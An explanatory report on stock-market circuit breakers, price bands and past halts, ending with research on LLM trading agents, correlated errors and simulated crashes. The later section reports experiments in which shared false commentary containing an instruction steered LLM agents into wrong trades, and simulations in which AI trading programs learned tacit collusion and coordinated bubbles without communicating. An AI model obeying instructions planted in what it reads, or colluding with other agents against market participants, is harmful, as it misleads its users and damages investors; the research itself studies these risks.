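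If the best ask falls to the lower edge, or the best bid rises to the upper edge, the share enters a "limit state". Traders then have 15 seconds to fill or cancel the orders at that price. If they don't, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading for five minutes.

The band responds to how fast a price moves rather than how far. A large company's share could fall 1% a minute for half an hour, losing about a quarter of its value, without reaching the edge of the band, because the band would move down with it. The market-wide halt instead depends on the market's total fall since the previous day's close, however quickly it happened.

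US shares and funds entered limit states 97,195 times in 2025, according to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026). About one in nine led to a pause, for a total of 10,763 pauses, or about 43 a day, up from 8,787 in 2024. The committee, which represents the exchanges and the brokerage industry's self-regulator, saw no need to change the daytime bands. But whether the pauses helped can't be judged from these counts, because nobody knows what prices would have done without them.

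The bands have so far covered only regular trading hours, from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq plan to extend their hours from 6 December 2026, according to Morningstar's *NYSE Just Extended Options Trading Hours. It's Only the Beginning* (2026). A new set of bands will apply from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets the lower edge 20% below the lower of the closing price and the last price at 7:45 p.m., and the upper edge 20% above the higher of the two. These bands stay fixed all night, and reaching an edge does not pause trading.

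Suppose a share closes at $100 and trades at $90 at 7:45 p.m. Its overnight band runs from $72 to $120. If news at 10 p.m. makes the share worth $60, nobody can sell it below $72, and no rational buyer will pay that much. The listing exchange can halt trading in the share, but the halt then lasts for the rest of the night.

In September 2026, roundtable participants warned the SEC that a proposed price band for round-the-clock markets could leave shares trading at unrealistic prices (Clancy, 2026, *Limit band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned*). The SEC points out that private venues already use 20% bands overnight, and the exchanges will gather data before they propose a permanent version.

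### How the market-wide halt got its thresholds

On 19 October 1987 the Dow fell 22.6%, and a year later US exchanges adopted the first market-wide circuit breakers. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchange representatives wrote with advisers from firms such as BlackRock and Citadel Securities, describes the many changes to them since.

The circuit breakers first tripped on 27 October 1997. At 2:36 p.m. the Dow was down 350 points, or 4.5%, and trading stopped for half an hour. When trading resumed, the index lost another 200 points in 24 minutes, which closed the market for the day. SEC staff later concluded that the thresholds were too low. The Dow had been down at least 4.5% on 11 earlier days since 1945, and there was little sign in 1997 of a shortage of buyers.

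The exchanges raised the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30% in 1998. The Dow fell about 9% in the Flash Crash, so no market-wide halt took place. The current thresholds of 7%, 13% and 20% date from 2012 and are based on the broader S&P 500. The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day, and neither can start at or after 3:25 p.m.

### The case for a pause

A pause gives buyers time to arrive, people time to check whether a price is real, and brokers time to ask clients for instructions or more margin. In the earlier example of ten funds with the same portfolio, prices fell nearly four times as far once half the liquidity had gone, so a pause that brings buyers back should limit the fall. But the funds' borrowing does not change during the pause, and they cannot sell to meet a margin call.

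Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, compare such price falls to bank runs. A trader who expects others to sell has a reason to sell first, even if they would otherwise have kept their shares. The researchers describe circuit breakers as the standard tool against these runs, but a poorly understood one.

Another argument for circuit breakers is that a market in disorder will stop anyway. The presidential task force on the 1987 crash, quoted by the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group, said that disorder had in effect halted trading and that it was better to design halts in advance. The Flash Crash supports this, because trading restarted in an orderly way after the E-mini's planned pause but not after firms paused separately.

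### The case against

A halt stops people from selling when they most want to, and it hides the price while it lasts. Traders also know it is coming, and if they rush to sell before trading stops, they help cause the fall that triggers it. Economists call this the magnet effect. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, showed in theory how traders who sell early to avoid a halt can make prices swing more. He also considered a main market and a smaller linked one that halt together, and found that some traders move to the smaller market, where prices become more volatile.

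According to *Critical Market Crashes*, some critics of circuit breakers point to the 1987 crash, when countries with strict breakers, such as France, Switzerland and Israel, had some of the largest losses. This is weak evidence against breakers because three countries can differ in many other ways.

Exchanges can also use a price limit, which lets trading continue but not beyond a set price, as the new overnight bands do. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) found that, in a simulated market, limits and halts held back falling prices about equally well when both used the same settings. Halts did better in some cases, but the paper applies that finding only to mistaken orders in individual shares. According to the paper, a circuit breaker on a whole index can make some traders rush to sell and cause a sharp fall.

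### How a halt can pull prices towards it

The most complete argument for the magnet effect comes from Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. Nobody in their model needs to panic. It goes as follows:

1. Some investors are more optimistic than others. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares than their own money would allow.
2. While the market is open, this is fairly safe. If prices fall, an optimist can sell a little at a time and repay the loan before it exceeds the value of the shares.
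3. During a halt the optimist can't sell, whatever news arrives. Anyone who enters the halt with borrowed money could be bankrupt when trading resumes, so nobody wants to.
4. Optimists therefore sell shares before the halt to repay their loans, and only pessimists are left to buy them. On an ordinary day the price is roughly an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth. At the moment of the halt, it has to be low enough for the pessimists.
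5. Investors can see this coming, so the price moves towards the pessimists' valuation as soon as a halt becomes likely. Bad news now lowers the price both because the shares are worth less and because a halt is closer. Price swings grow, which makes the halt more likely still.

In an invented example, the market closed yesterday at 100, and trading halts if it falls to 93. Optimists have 70% of the money, and pessimists value the market 4% lower than optimists do. The halt comes when the pessimists' valuation reaches 93. The optimists' valuation is then 96.9, and the average weighted by money is 95.7. News that would have lowered the market by 4.3% has therefore caused a 7% fall and a halt.

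In the basic model, trading stops for the rest of the session. This is close to the American 20% halt, but not to a 15-minute pause, in which investors can lose much less. A fund with a leverage of 2 might reasonably keep its loans through such a short pause, so the effect should be weaker.

In the model, a halt can leave traders better off overall when they trade mainly on mistaken beliefs, though it gets in the way of useful trades when they trade mainly to share risk. The paper's data analysis supports its predictions about prices, but measuring which kind of trading dominates on a bad day is much harder.

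Triggering halts on volatility instead of price might weaken the magnet effect. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* models a market in which the mere existence of a price threshold attracts the price, and finds that a halt triggered by volatility has milder side effects. None of the halts in the table above is triggered this way.

### 24 August 2015: more than a thousand pauses

Researchers would ideally measure the effect of a halt by comparing two markets that received the same news, only one of which halted trading, but such pairs are rare. The best-documented halts come from the United States and China.

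Before US shares opened on Monday 24 August 2015, Asian markets had fallen sharply and US futures were at their 5% limit. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints the opening summary of the SEC staff's study of that morning. SPY opened 5.2% down, was 7.8% down by 9:35, and had risen past its opening price by 9:40. Buy and sell orders near the market price were more than 70% below normal for the largest companies and more than 90% below normal for exchange-traded funds and similar products.

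Limit up-limit down paused trading 1,278 times that day. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of the pauses were in 327 exchange-traded products, about three each, while about 80% of such products had none.

An exchange-traded fund is worth the sum of its holdings, so market makers normally buy it when it gets too cheap and sell the shares it holds. On the morning of August 24, 2015, they often could not sell those shares safely, because many stocks on the New York Stock Exchange had not opened. By 9:35 the exchange had opened trading in only 38% of the S&P 500 stocks listed there. A market maker who can't hedge quotes worse prices or stops quoting. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the trading pauses in funds to a surge in trading combined with a fall in liquidity supply.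 Funds that usually moved closely with the S&P 500 were more likely to pause.

The bands themselves were another cause. *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump* (Nadig, 2015) reports that about 60% of the pauses happened while prices were rising from their lows. Suppose a fund worth $100 with a 10% band has dropped to $70. If each restart goes no further than the edge of the band, the price has to climb to $77, $84.70 and $93.17, with a five-minute pause at each step, before it can reach $100. Bands meant to stop trades at unrealistic prices would then keep the price unrealistic for at least 15 minutes.

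The market-wide halt did not trigger, although it probably should have under its own rules. The S&P 500 index was down only 5.2% because it still used Friday's closing prices for shares that had not yet opened on their home exchange. At up-to-date prices, the shares held by SPY were down 8%, past the 7% threshold for a halt.

SPY's recovery within minutes shows that prices can rebound without a market-wide pause. But more than a thousand smaller pauses were in force around it, so we can't tell from that morning what an uninterrupted market would have done. Comparing the funds that paused with those that didn't can't isolate the effect of the pauses either, because large price moves triggered them.

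### China, January 2016: two days of halts

China introduced a market-wide breaker at the start of 2016. If the main share index fell 5%, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and at 7% it stopped for the day. The index hit both thresholds on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the trading day lasted less than half an hour. The regulator then suspended the breaker, which had tripped on two of its first four days, according to an MIT Sloan account of Chen's research.

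The magnet effect fits this episode better than any other. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so anyone who still held shares after the first pause had good reason to sell before the second one locked them in overnight. The American rules had a similar flaw in 1997, when the market closed early after hitting thresholds at falls of about 4.5% and 7%. In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Wang, Kim and colleagues also looked for spillovers between China's A shares and the separate class of B shares, and they concluded that the breakers had failed.

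With only two days of data, it is hard to separate the effect of the breaker from that of the bad news that triggered it. Chinese shares kept falling later that month after the breaker was removed, so the news alone could have caused much of the damage. The better evidence against the breaker is how fast prices fell between the two thresholds, since investors received little new information in those few minutes.

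### March 2020: four halts in ten days

As the pandemic spread, US shares hit the 7% threshold four times.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The halts worked mechanically. More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading on time, and every S&P 500 company was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Its main evidence is that quoted prices soon settled down from second to second after each restart.

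*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* partly disagrees. It finds that volatility and spreads rose immediately after trading resumed, but so did trading volume and especially purchases of the hardest-hit shares. It concludes that the halts helped overall. Investment Executive reports that the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade group, similarly found that selling pressure eased and prices became more informative, although spreads widened. These findings are compatible if trading was rough for the first few minutes and then improved.

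The halts stopped trading in all US shares at once, so no US shares kept trading as a comparison. Researchers have to compare the halts with other days or other markets, or look at differences between shares. Prices often swing less some time after a crash even without a halt, so some of the calm after each halt would probably have come anyway. The working group and the trade group also represent exchanges, which run the halts.

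The working group also argued against the magnet effect. Prices kept falling after each halt and settled at levels unrelated to the thresholds, and on 16 March the index came within a percentage point of the 13% threshold without reaching it. This is not a strong test, because the theory concerns what happens just before a halt, and three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after one second. Only the 18 March halt followed a long approach to the threshold.

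South Korea has since had more halts. On 29 July 2026 its main share index, the KOSPI, fell more than 8% as investors sold shares in chip companies over doubts about spending on artificial intelligence, and the exchange stopped trading for 20 minutes. This was the eighth activation, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026), compared with six American halts in 1997 and 2020. Silva (2026), in *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading*, reports another 20-minute halt on 15 October, for both the KOSPI and the smaller Kosdaq market. Repeated halts at the same threshold should make it easier for researchers to see whether selling speeds up as the index approaches it.

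### What makes a halt work better

The episodes provide more evidence on how to design a halt than on whether to have one. Linked markets should stop and restart together, because otherwise people keep trading in whichever is still open. In March 2020, the futures exchange CME learned of each stock market halt on a conference call and stopped its contracts by hand about a minute later. About 4,400 contracts traded during those delays.

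Futures had also reached their 5% overnight limit before three of the four halts, so traders could not see how far prices would fall when shares opened. In October 2020 CME widened the limit to 7% to match the threshold for shares. It also began reopening its share-index futures ten minutes into a 15-minute halt, which gives traders a price to work from before shares restart. Optiver, a large trading firm, says in *Market-wide circuit breakers* that the two markets still lack common rules before the opening. It wants futures to pause and reopen during those hours, as they do during the day, instead of staying stuck at a limit.

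A halt also depends on the data that trigger it. After August 2015, the index provider began using prices from all exchanges, which fixed the fault that had kept the market-wide halt from tripping. In 2021, the working group noted that the S&P 500 figure still had no fully independent backup, and the provider said it would arrange one.

Traders need to know the thresholds in advance, although this also makes the magnet effect possible. Secret thresholds would make it harder to sell just ahead of a halt, but firms would have to guess them and might stop their own systems early. The evidence from China and from 1997 suggests that the distance between thresholds matters more than whether they are secret. The current American thresholds are six or seven percentage points apart, and the first two each trigger a pause of only 15 minutes.

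Familiarity with trading halts seems to help. Some industry experts questioned the early-morning halts after 9 March 2020 but came to accept them over the next two weeks. Shares resumed trading fastest after the 18 March halt, though this may be because it was the only halt to begin after all shares had opened. The exchanges already test the halt four times a year, and the working group recommended that major trading firms take part in these tests at least once a year and practise sending orders after the restart.

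Reopening a paused share needs as much care as pausing it. In August 2015 the exchanges had no common procedure for reopening, and the ICI, the trade association for US investment funds, thought this may have added to the volatility. Some exchanges have since limited how far a reopening auction can move the price. If orders would push it further, they extend the auction so that more buyers or sellers can arrive. In March 2020, exchange-traded products with this safeguard were less likely to pause again within half an hour than those without it. The two groups came from different exchanges and may have differed in other ways, but Nasdaq has since adopted the safeguard too.

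Finally, traders need to know which trades will stand. Some firms stopped trading during the Flash Crash partly because they were unsure of this. In 2015, an SEC commissioner asked whether doubts about trade cancellations had distorted fund prices, according to Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*.

The problem remained in March 2020. Exchanges cancelled about 5,000 options trades made after the halts had begun, while CME let all its late futures trades stand. A trader who had hedged one with the other in that minute could have been left with only the futures. Nasdaq plans to apply its existing rules on clearly mistaken trades to the new overnight hours, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026).

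## Do AI trading agents act alike, and does that make markets more fragile?

The programs that sold together in August 2007 and in the Flash Crash mostly followed rules that people had written in advance. Firms now also build AI trading agents on large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text. These agents can repeatedly read the news, form a view of a share and choose an order without asking a person each time. Many of them run on the same few LLMs and read the same news, so they may all try to sell at once, even if no firm has copied another's strategy.

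### How much real money AI agents trade

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, write that the broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 "agentic" trading accounts by September 2026. They also name services such as Composer and RockAlpha, where LLM agents manage real capital. Using AI for advice is very different from letting it trade, and Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, cites a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors in which 62% said they used AI tools for investment decisions but only 22% used them to help with portfolio decisions.

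These figures count people and accounts rather than money. If each Robinhood account held $5,000, which is only a guess, the accounts would hold $750 million in total, while the US stock market is worth tens of trillions. In Kohli's main scenario, AI agents manage 5% of the market, which would be trillions of dollars.

Researchers have also mostly avoided trading real money. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 185 studies. In 80 of them, researchers tested a program's trading decisions on past prices, in a simulated market, on a benchmark or in live trading. Only 47 of the 80 included explicit trading costs, so many of the reported profits are probably too high. Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic designs for trading agents. Seven came with public code, and none of the seven includes code to send orders to a broker.

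The evidence on how these agents affect prices therefore comes almost entirely from simulated markets. A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible, but it can't show how often it happens in real markets.

### Why more traders don't always average out their errors

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, split each agent's trade into two parts. The corrective part pushes the price towards the asset's true value. If a share worth $120 trades at $100, the corrective part is a purchase. The non-corrective part is everything else, such as trading in response to a recent trend or a shortage of cash. It need not be a mistake, but it moves the price for reasons unrelated to the gap between price and value.

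If the agents' non-corrective parts are unrelated, some buy while others sell, and the effects mostly cancel out. Suppose instead that there are *N* agents, that each one's non-corrective part has variance σ² (the square of its typical size), and that the average correlation between any two is ρ. The variance of the sum has *N* terms of σ², one per agent, and *N*(*N* − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average:

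[*N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ²] / *N*² = (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

The first term on the right shrinks towards zero as agents join. The second term, ρσ², does not contain *N*, so adding agents does not reduce it. Ross and colleagues call it a risk floor.

For example, suppose each agent typically misjudges a share's value by $10. The table shows the typical error of their average.

| Number of agents | Unrelated errors (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
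|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 10 | $3.16 | $4.36 | $7.42 |
| 100 | $1.00 | $3.30 | $7.11 |
| 10,000 | $0.10 | $3.16 | $7.07 |

If the correlation between agents' errors is 0.5, ten thousand agents together are no more accurate than two independent ones. In general, a very large group whose errors have correlation ρ is about as accurate as 1/ρ independent agents.

### More capable models traded more alike

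To measure the correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven LLMs the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied in the gap between price and value, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario, fitted each model's trades to the price gap, and treated the part of the trades that the gap did not explain as non-corrective.

The average non-corrective variance of a single model was 0.021, and the estimated floor was 0.010, so the correlation was about 0.5, as in the last column of the table. Random groups of two to eight models came close to the formula's predictions, as expected, because the formula is algebra. Nobody has tested whether the correlation stays this high among thousands of agents in a market.

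Among the 21 pairs of the seven models, those with higher average capability made more similar non-corrective trades. This was true whether the researchers measured capability by an exam-style test of knowledge and reasoning or by people's votes in a public comparison of chatbots. After controlling for capability, models from the same company were not detectably more alike than models from different companies. If that is right, a bank that replaces one company's best model with another's may do little to make its trading more independent.

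The result is less certain than its *p*-value of 0.001 suggests, because each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent observations. Less capable models may also give more erratic answers, and random variation lowers a model's correlation with every other model. Part of the pattern could therefore be that better models are more consistent, not that they share more biases. Two models that both respond sensibly to an analyst's view would also count as correlated, because the researchers removed only the response to the price gap.

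Other studies point the same way. Ross and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 LLMs that found roughly 60% agreement on incorrect answers. Wang and Saxena cite a prediction-market study in which ten LLM forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Ross and colleagues suggest that models agree because capable ones learn the same patterns from overlapping data, or because training on human preferences pushes them towards the same answers, but they tested neither explanation.

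### When agreement helps and when it hurts

Similar trades are useful if they are the right trades. In their second experiment, Ross and colleagues simulated a market in one asset for 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at $100, jumped to $120 about a third of the way through and fell to $90 after about two thirds. LLM agents received a noisy signal of the true value and traded alongside noise traders, who bought and sold at random.

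For each of the three models, the price stayed closer to the true value as LLM agents replaced noise traders. This is not very surprising, since the agents had information about the value and the noise traders had none. With only LLM agents in the market, the average gap between price and value was about $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini did best because it placed the largest orders for a given gap.

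In the third experiment, every agent also read eight pieces of market commentary each round. When the commentary was neutral, mixing good and bad news, the LLM agents still kept the price closer to the true value than noise traders did. In the other version, all eight pieces said the value signal was 25% to 30% too high and told agents to trade on a lower estimate. When the true value was $120, an agent that believed this would estimate it at about $92 to $96, so it would sell at $100 when it should buy.

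The average gap between price and value then grew with the LLM agents' share of the market. With only LLM agents trading, it was five to seven times as large as with only noise traders. Under neutral commentary, every order had pushed the price in the right direction. Under the false commentary, 68% of Gemini's orders did, compared with 54% of Haiku's and 42% of those from Sonnet, the most capable of the three.

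This is a severe test. Real commentary is rarely unanimous. The false version also included an instruction, so the experiment partly measured how readily the models obey text they read. Each market contained only one kind of LLM, but the agents made the same errors mainly because the researchers gave them all the same false text. Agents from many companies would have the same problem if they all subscribed to the same news feed.

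### Markets with several kinds of model

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits* (a separate group from Wang and Saxena), studied whether LLMs create price bubbles without any false news. They repeated a laboratory experiment in which six people forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods. The asset pays an average dividend of 3 per period and the interest rate is 5%, so it is worth 3/0.05 = 60. The market price depends on the forecasts:

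price = (average forecast for the next period + 3) / 1.05

The price is 60 if everyone forecasts 60 and about 98 if everyone forecasts 100. Forecasters who all make the same mistake therefore see only a small error and have little reason to change their forecasts. In the original experiment, five of the six groups of people produced bubbles.

Saxena and colleagues tested 15 LLMs, using six copies of one model in each market. Five models produced bubbles in some or all runs. Seven produced no bubbles, but their forecasts were biased or unstable in other ways. The forecasts of the other three, GPT-5 Mini and two versions of Gemini Flash, stayed at or very near 60, the asset's fundamental value. Bubbles came mostly from models of middling ability, which could extrapolate a trend but did not work out what the asset was worth. In these markets, agreement among the most capable models made prices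 very stable.

Then the researchers put six different models in one market. Only two of the six produced bubbles when trading among copies of themselves, yet bubbles formed in about half of the 50 mixed-market runs. Some appeared after 25 calm periods. The price went well above 650, which could not have happened if the two models that usually forecast 60 had kept doing so.

A simpler test showed why. In a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B, which tends to follow trends, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash each began by forecasting 60 but switched to following the trend after earning less than they could have, much as traders do in heuristic-switching models. Gemini-3-Flash also tried to predict the others' forecasts. It earned 536 points per period and made the price swings larger, while GPT-5 Mini earned 320 and made them smaller. A model that is safe among copies of itself can therefore behave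 differently among trend followers and profit from doing so.

The agents in this experiment only make forecasts. They can't run out of money, and no outside buyer steps in when the price is absurd, so the size of these bubbles is weak evidence about real markets. The change in behaviour is more useful, because it wouldn't show up in tests of one model on its own.

LLMs can also fail to trade at all. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated with LLMs a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith, in which eleven buyers each know the most they can pay and eleven sellers each know the least they can accept. Economic theory predicts six trades per round at about $2.00, and people get close to that within a few rounds.

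| Fifth round | Trades | Average price | Price spread around $2.00 | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (1962) | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |

The GPT-5.4 agents improved their offers one cent at a time and waited for the other side to give in. Because they all did this, many rounds reached the 300-turn limit before the agents had made all the profitable trades. In the fourth round, they achieved only 36% of the possible gains, or about $2.70 of $7.50. More turns would probably have helped. The smallest model did best, as in a few other studies, though Struski and colleagues did not design the experiment to test the effect of size.

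### How many similar agents make a crash

Wang and Saxena asked how many agents have to act alike before a market crashes. They first gave three LLMs (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) 108 market situations each, and recorded how often each model bought, sold or held 300 shares. All three usually sold everything when they read an unsourced report that the company was under investigation. But when prices fell without news, GPT-5.6 Luna did nothing, DeepSeek tended to sell once it had a loss, and Gemini often bought but sometimes sold.

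The researchers then built a simulated market in a single stock worth $100 a share. Value traders buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above. Each AI agent holds 300 shares, makes a decision every four minutes and trades with the probabilities the researchers had measured. They defined a crash as a fall of at least 5% within the hour.

When the report was false, 100 DeepSeek agents caused a crash in 2% of runs, 150 in 30%, 200 in 92% and 300 in every run. The other two models gave similar results. Together, 300 agents hold 90,000 shares. In the same market, a program that sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowered the price by only 2.6%. The agents lowered the price more with fewer shares because each sold everything in one order and all the orders arrived within four minutes, faster than value traders could buy.

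The agents could make things worse even without false news. When the 120,000-share program ran alongside 300 DeepSeek agents, the market crashed in 94% of runs because the agents sold as their losses grew. GPT-5.6 Luna agents did not react to the program. Three models that respond alike to news may therefore respond quite differently to a falling price.

The number of agents needed to crash the market grows with the market's size. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents were enough. That is about 1% of Robinhood's agentic accounts, but each of those agents would need to hold about $30,000 of the same share and react as if they all ran the same model. When each agent had its own decision interval of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in 13% of runs instead of 100%, though 600 still did so in 97%.

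Wang and Saxena tested two controls that work without consulting the LLM. An automatic halt freezes the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually fast fall. A hard limit caps each agent's position and stops it from trading after it has lost 3%. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| | False report | Sale of 120,000 shares | Larger sale, similar to the Flash Crash |
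|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Agents with automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents with hard limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |

The effect of a limit depends heavily on its details. When the researchers replaced the hard limit with a stop-loss, which sells the position after a 3% loss, 400 of 450 shocks ended with the price down by more than half. Each wave of sales pushed more agents past their thresholds, much like the forced sales of leveraged funds in 2007. The fall in the last column also grew, from 17.3% to 35.9%, when agents made decisions every minute instead of every four minutes.

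The price bands that pause trading in individual US shares never triggered in 300 runs with the false report, because the orders arrived over several minutes and the band moved down with the price. None of the 15 designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the LLM. In one popular design, the LLM takes more than four minutes to decide. None of the seven public code releases enforces a loss limit outside the model.

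The automatic halt probably looks better in the simulation than it would in a real market, because it freezes only the AI agents while the value traders keep buying. In the Flash Crash, many firms' systems stopped at about the same time, and the buyers disappeared along with the sellers. If AI agents became a large share of the buyers, freezing all of them could cause a similar shortage. The halt also triggers when nothing is wrong, up to 2.4 times in a calm hour with 400 Gemini agents.

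### Shared models or shared rules

Kohli's simulation suggests that spreading agents across more AI companies would do little to prevent market-wide selling. It uses 33 years of real share returns to model AI agents managing the savings of millions of households. Each agent forms views on 20 shares, adjusts its client's portfolio and runs an automatic risk check every day. Half of the agents cut their holdings when prices become more volatile, and three in ten halve their holdings after a 15% loss.

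Kohli assumes that the agents' views are about as correlated as Ross and colleagues found. On that assumption, and with one company holding 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, the agents' views are equivalent to those of about two independent investors. Even perfect diversity among companies would raise the figure only to 3.5, because the views of different companies' models are also correlated.

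Kohli then measures the five-day fall in the whole market that agents cause in the worst 1% of cases. The fall is 0.62% when agents manage 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. It is 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with an older type of automated adviser that has the same views but reviews each client once a month. The fall does not grow when more agents use the same company's model, because the agents' views mostly move money from one share to another, while their automatic risk checks sell everything at once.

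Average market volatility barely changes, rising from 19.5% a year without agents to 19.7% when agents manage 15% of the market, so a regulator who watched only volatility would miss the problem. Kohli also replayed past crises with agents added. Agents managing 10% of the market would have deepened the 2020 crash by about 8.6 percentage points. In 2008 they would have sold early and bought back before the bottom, and the final low would have been slightly higher.

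Three measures together cut the worst falls by 63%, with no measurable cost to clients: spreading out the thresholds in the risk checks, trading more slowly, and limiting how much agents can trade at once. Adding more AI companies changed the worst falls by 0.2%.

This contrast depends partly on how Kohli built the model. Kohli assumed the risk checks rather than observing them in real AI advisers, and the agents' ordinary views can't cause much market-wide selling because agents use them mainly to choose between shares. When Kohli made every agent too pessimistic for five days, the market fell by about 1.3% even with ten equal companies. When the error affected only one company's model, the market fell by 1.05% if that company had 80% of users and by 0.19% if it had 10%. Having more companies therefore protects the market against a fault in one model, but not against false news or a selling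 rule common to all of them.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), Federal Reserve staff writing in a personal capacity, draw a stricter conclusion in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. Using mathematical models with illustrative numbers, they argue that when many agents depend on one AI model, neither adding agents nor monitoring them can remove the shared risk, so the only remedy is to limit dependence on any single model beforehand. Their argument about monitoring assumes that a review cannot catch an irreversible action before it happens. That assumption seems too strong for trading, because a share sale is hard to reverse but a broker can block it before it reaches the market.

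Kohli's results support their worry about a fault in a dominant model, but suggest that limiting dependence on that model would not stop synchronized selling. Another problem, based on the results of Ross and colleagues, is that the best models from different companies may share many of the same errors.

### Collusion without an agreement

In Farmer's model of trading capital, traders who find the same pattern would earn more if they all agreed to trade less, but each would have a reason to break the agreement. AI programs may be able to solve this problem. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that simulated traders with private information learned to earn more than competition would allow, "without agreement, communication, or intent".

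Suppose two programs know that a share trading at $100 is worth $112, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1.

| | Program A buys | Program B buys | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 | 4,000 | $108 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Both hold back | 3,000 | 3,000 | $106 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| A cheats | 4,500 | 3,000 | $107.50 | $20,250 | $13,500 |

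If such chances come up repeatedly, both programs can hold back as long as the price doesn't rise above $106. If it does, both switch to 4,000 shares for a while. A program that cheats gains $2,250 once and then loses $2,000 in every round of punishment, so two rounds are enough to make cheating unprofitable. The programs don't need to communicate, because each can detect cheating from the price. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy.

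It works only if the price is easy to read. If other people's random orders often move the price by several dollars, a price of $107.50 proves nothing. The programs in the simulations still made high profits, but for a different reason. Goldstein (2026) explains in slides for a European Central Bank forum that the programs used Q-learning. Each program keeps a table of scores for every action in every situation, updates a score after each trade, and usually picks the action with the highest score.

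A program's profit depends more on luck when it buys 4,000 shares than when it buys 3,000. After an unlucky loss, the score for 4,000 falls and the program stops choosing it, so a score that is too low rarely gets corrected. A score that is too high does get corrected, because the program keeps choosing that action and updating the score with the results. Programs that learn this way tend to abandon aggressive trades, and all of them end up trading too little. Goldstein calls the price-trigger route "artificial intelligence" and the learning error "artificial stupidity". Both make the market less liquid and prices less informative.

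*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a follow-up in which the programs can plan ahead. The simulated market also contains investors who buy when prices rise. The planning programs buy together to push the price up, wait for these investors to join, and then sell together, which produces a bubble followed by something like a crash.

When trend following was strong, the programs learned to cooperate this way without communicating, even though such cooperation should be hard to sustain. Once the bubble is large, each program has a reason to sell before the others. If no bubble forms, there is little to lose, so the threat of punishment is weak.

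These results come from simulations in which the same programs trade against each other repeatedly. In a real market, a newcomer could take the profits that the others leave by holding back. Collusion would also be hard to prove from real market data, because slow or clumsy trading can look the same. Struski and colleagues make this point about LLMs, whose prices often stay away from the competitive level even without evidence of collusion. Authorities face a similar difficulty because, as Goldstein notes, they detect collusion between people by looking for explicit communication or shared intent.

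### Proposals from central-bank circles

By 2025, the International Monetary Fund, the Bank of England and other supervisors had named herding and dependence on a few AI models as possible threats to financial stability, according to Kohli. Wang and Saxena report that in mid-2026 the Bank of England said publicly that AI agents acting on their own might cause markets to collapse. In June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC chair 13 questions about herding and "correlated trading decisions" by AI agents at US brokers.

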